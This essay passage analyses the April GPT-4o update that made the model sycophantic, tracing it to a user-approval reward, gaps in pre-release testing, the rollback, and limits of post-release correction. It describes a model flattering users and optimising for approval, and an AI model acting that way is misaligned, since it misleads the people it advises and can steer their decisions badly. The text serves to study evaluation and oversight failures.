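OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it often tested many minor training changes separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

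Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company then reviewed the combined model in several ways:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
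| A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time |

OpenAI considered holding back the update because of a few testers' impressions, but released it because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

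The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

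This is good evidence for correcting models after release. Real use revealed within three days what weeks or months of preparation might have missed. OpenAI could go back because it still had the old model, whereas a department that has ruined its research culture can't restore it in a day.

But conditions favoured the correction, because the change was large enough for people to notice over a weekend. If the same shift had come in ten equal updates, each might have passed for ordinary variation. Restoring the earlier version also didn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a rare harm could have affected many people in those few days.

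OpenAI did run an A/B test on the combined model, so testing the changes one by one was not the only problem. The A/B test measured users' approval, and so did the new reward. This is like running a trust-region method's ratio test against the proxy instead of the true objective. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether the advice was good for users.

Some of those effects take time to appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Neth's objection about delay applies to this case, since a user who enjoys flattery today may months later regret a decision it encouraged.

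OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. The number or apparent size of the changes to training had been a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour would change.

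Rolling back one update restores only the previous version. If GPT-4o had already become a little more sycophantic with each earlier update, the rollback would have left that earlier drift in place. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the restored model's sycophancy with that of the original May 2024 model, and its account of the episode doesn't include this comparison.
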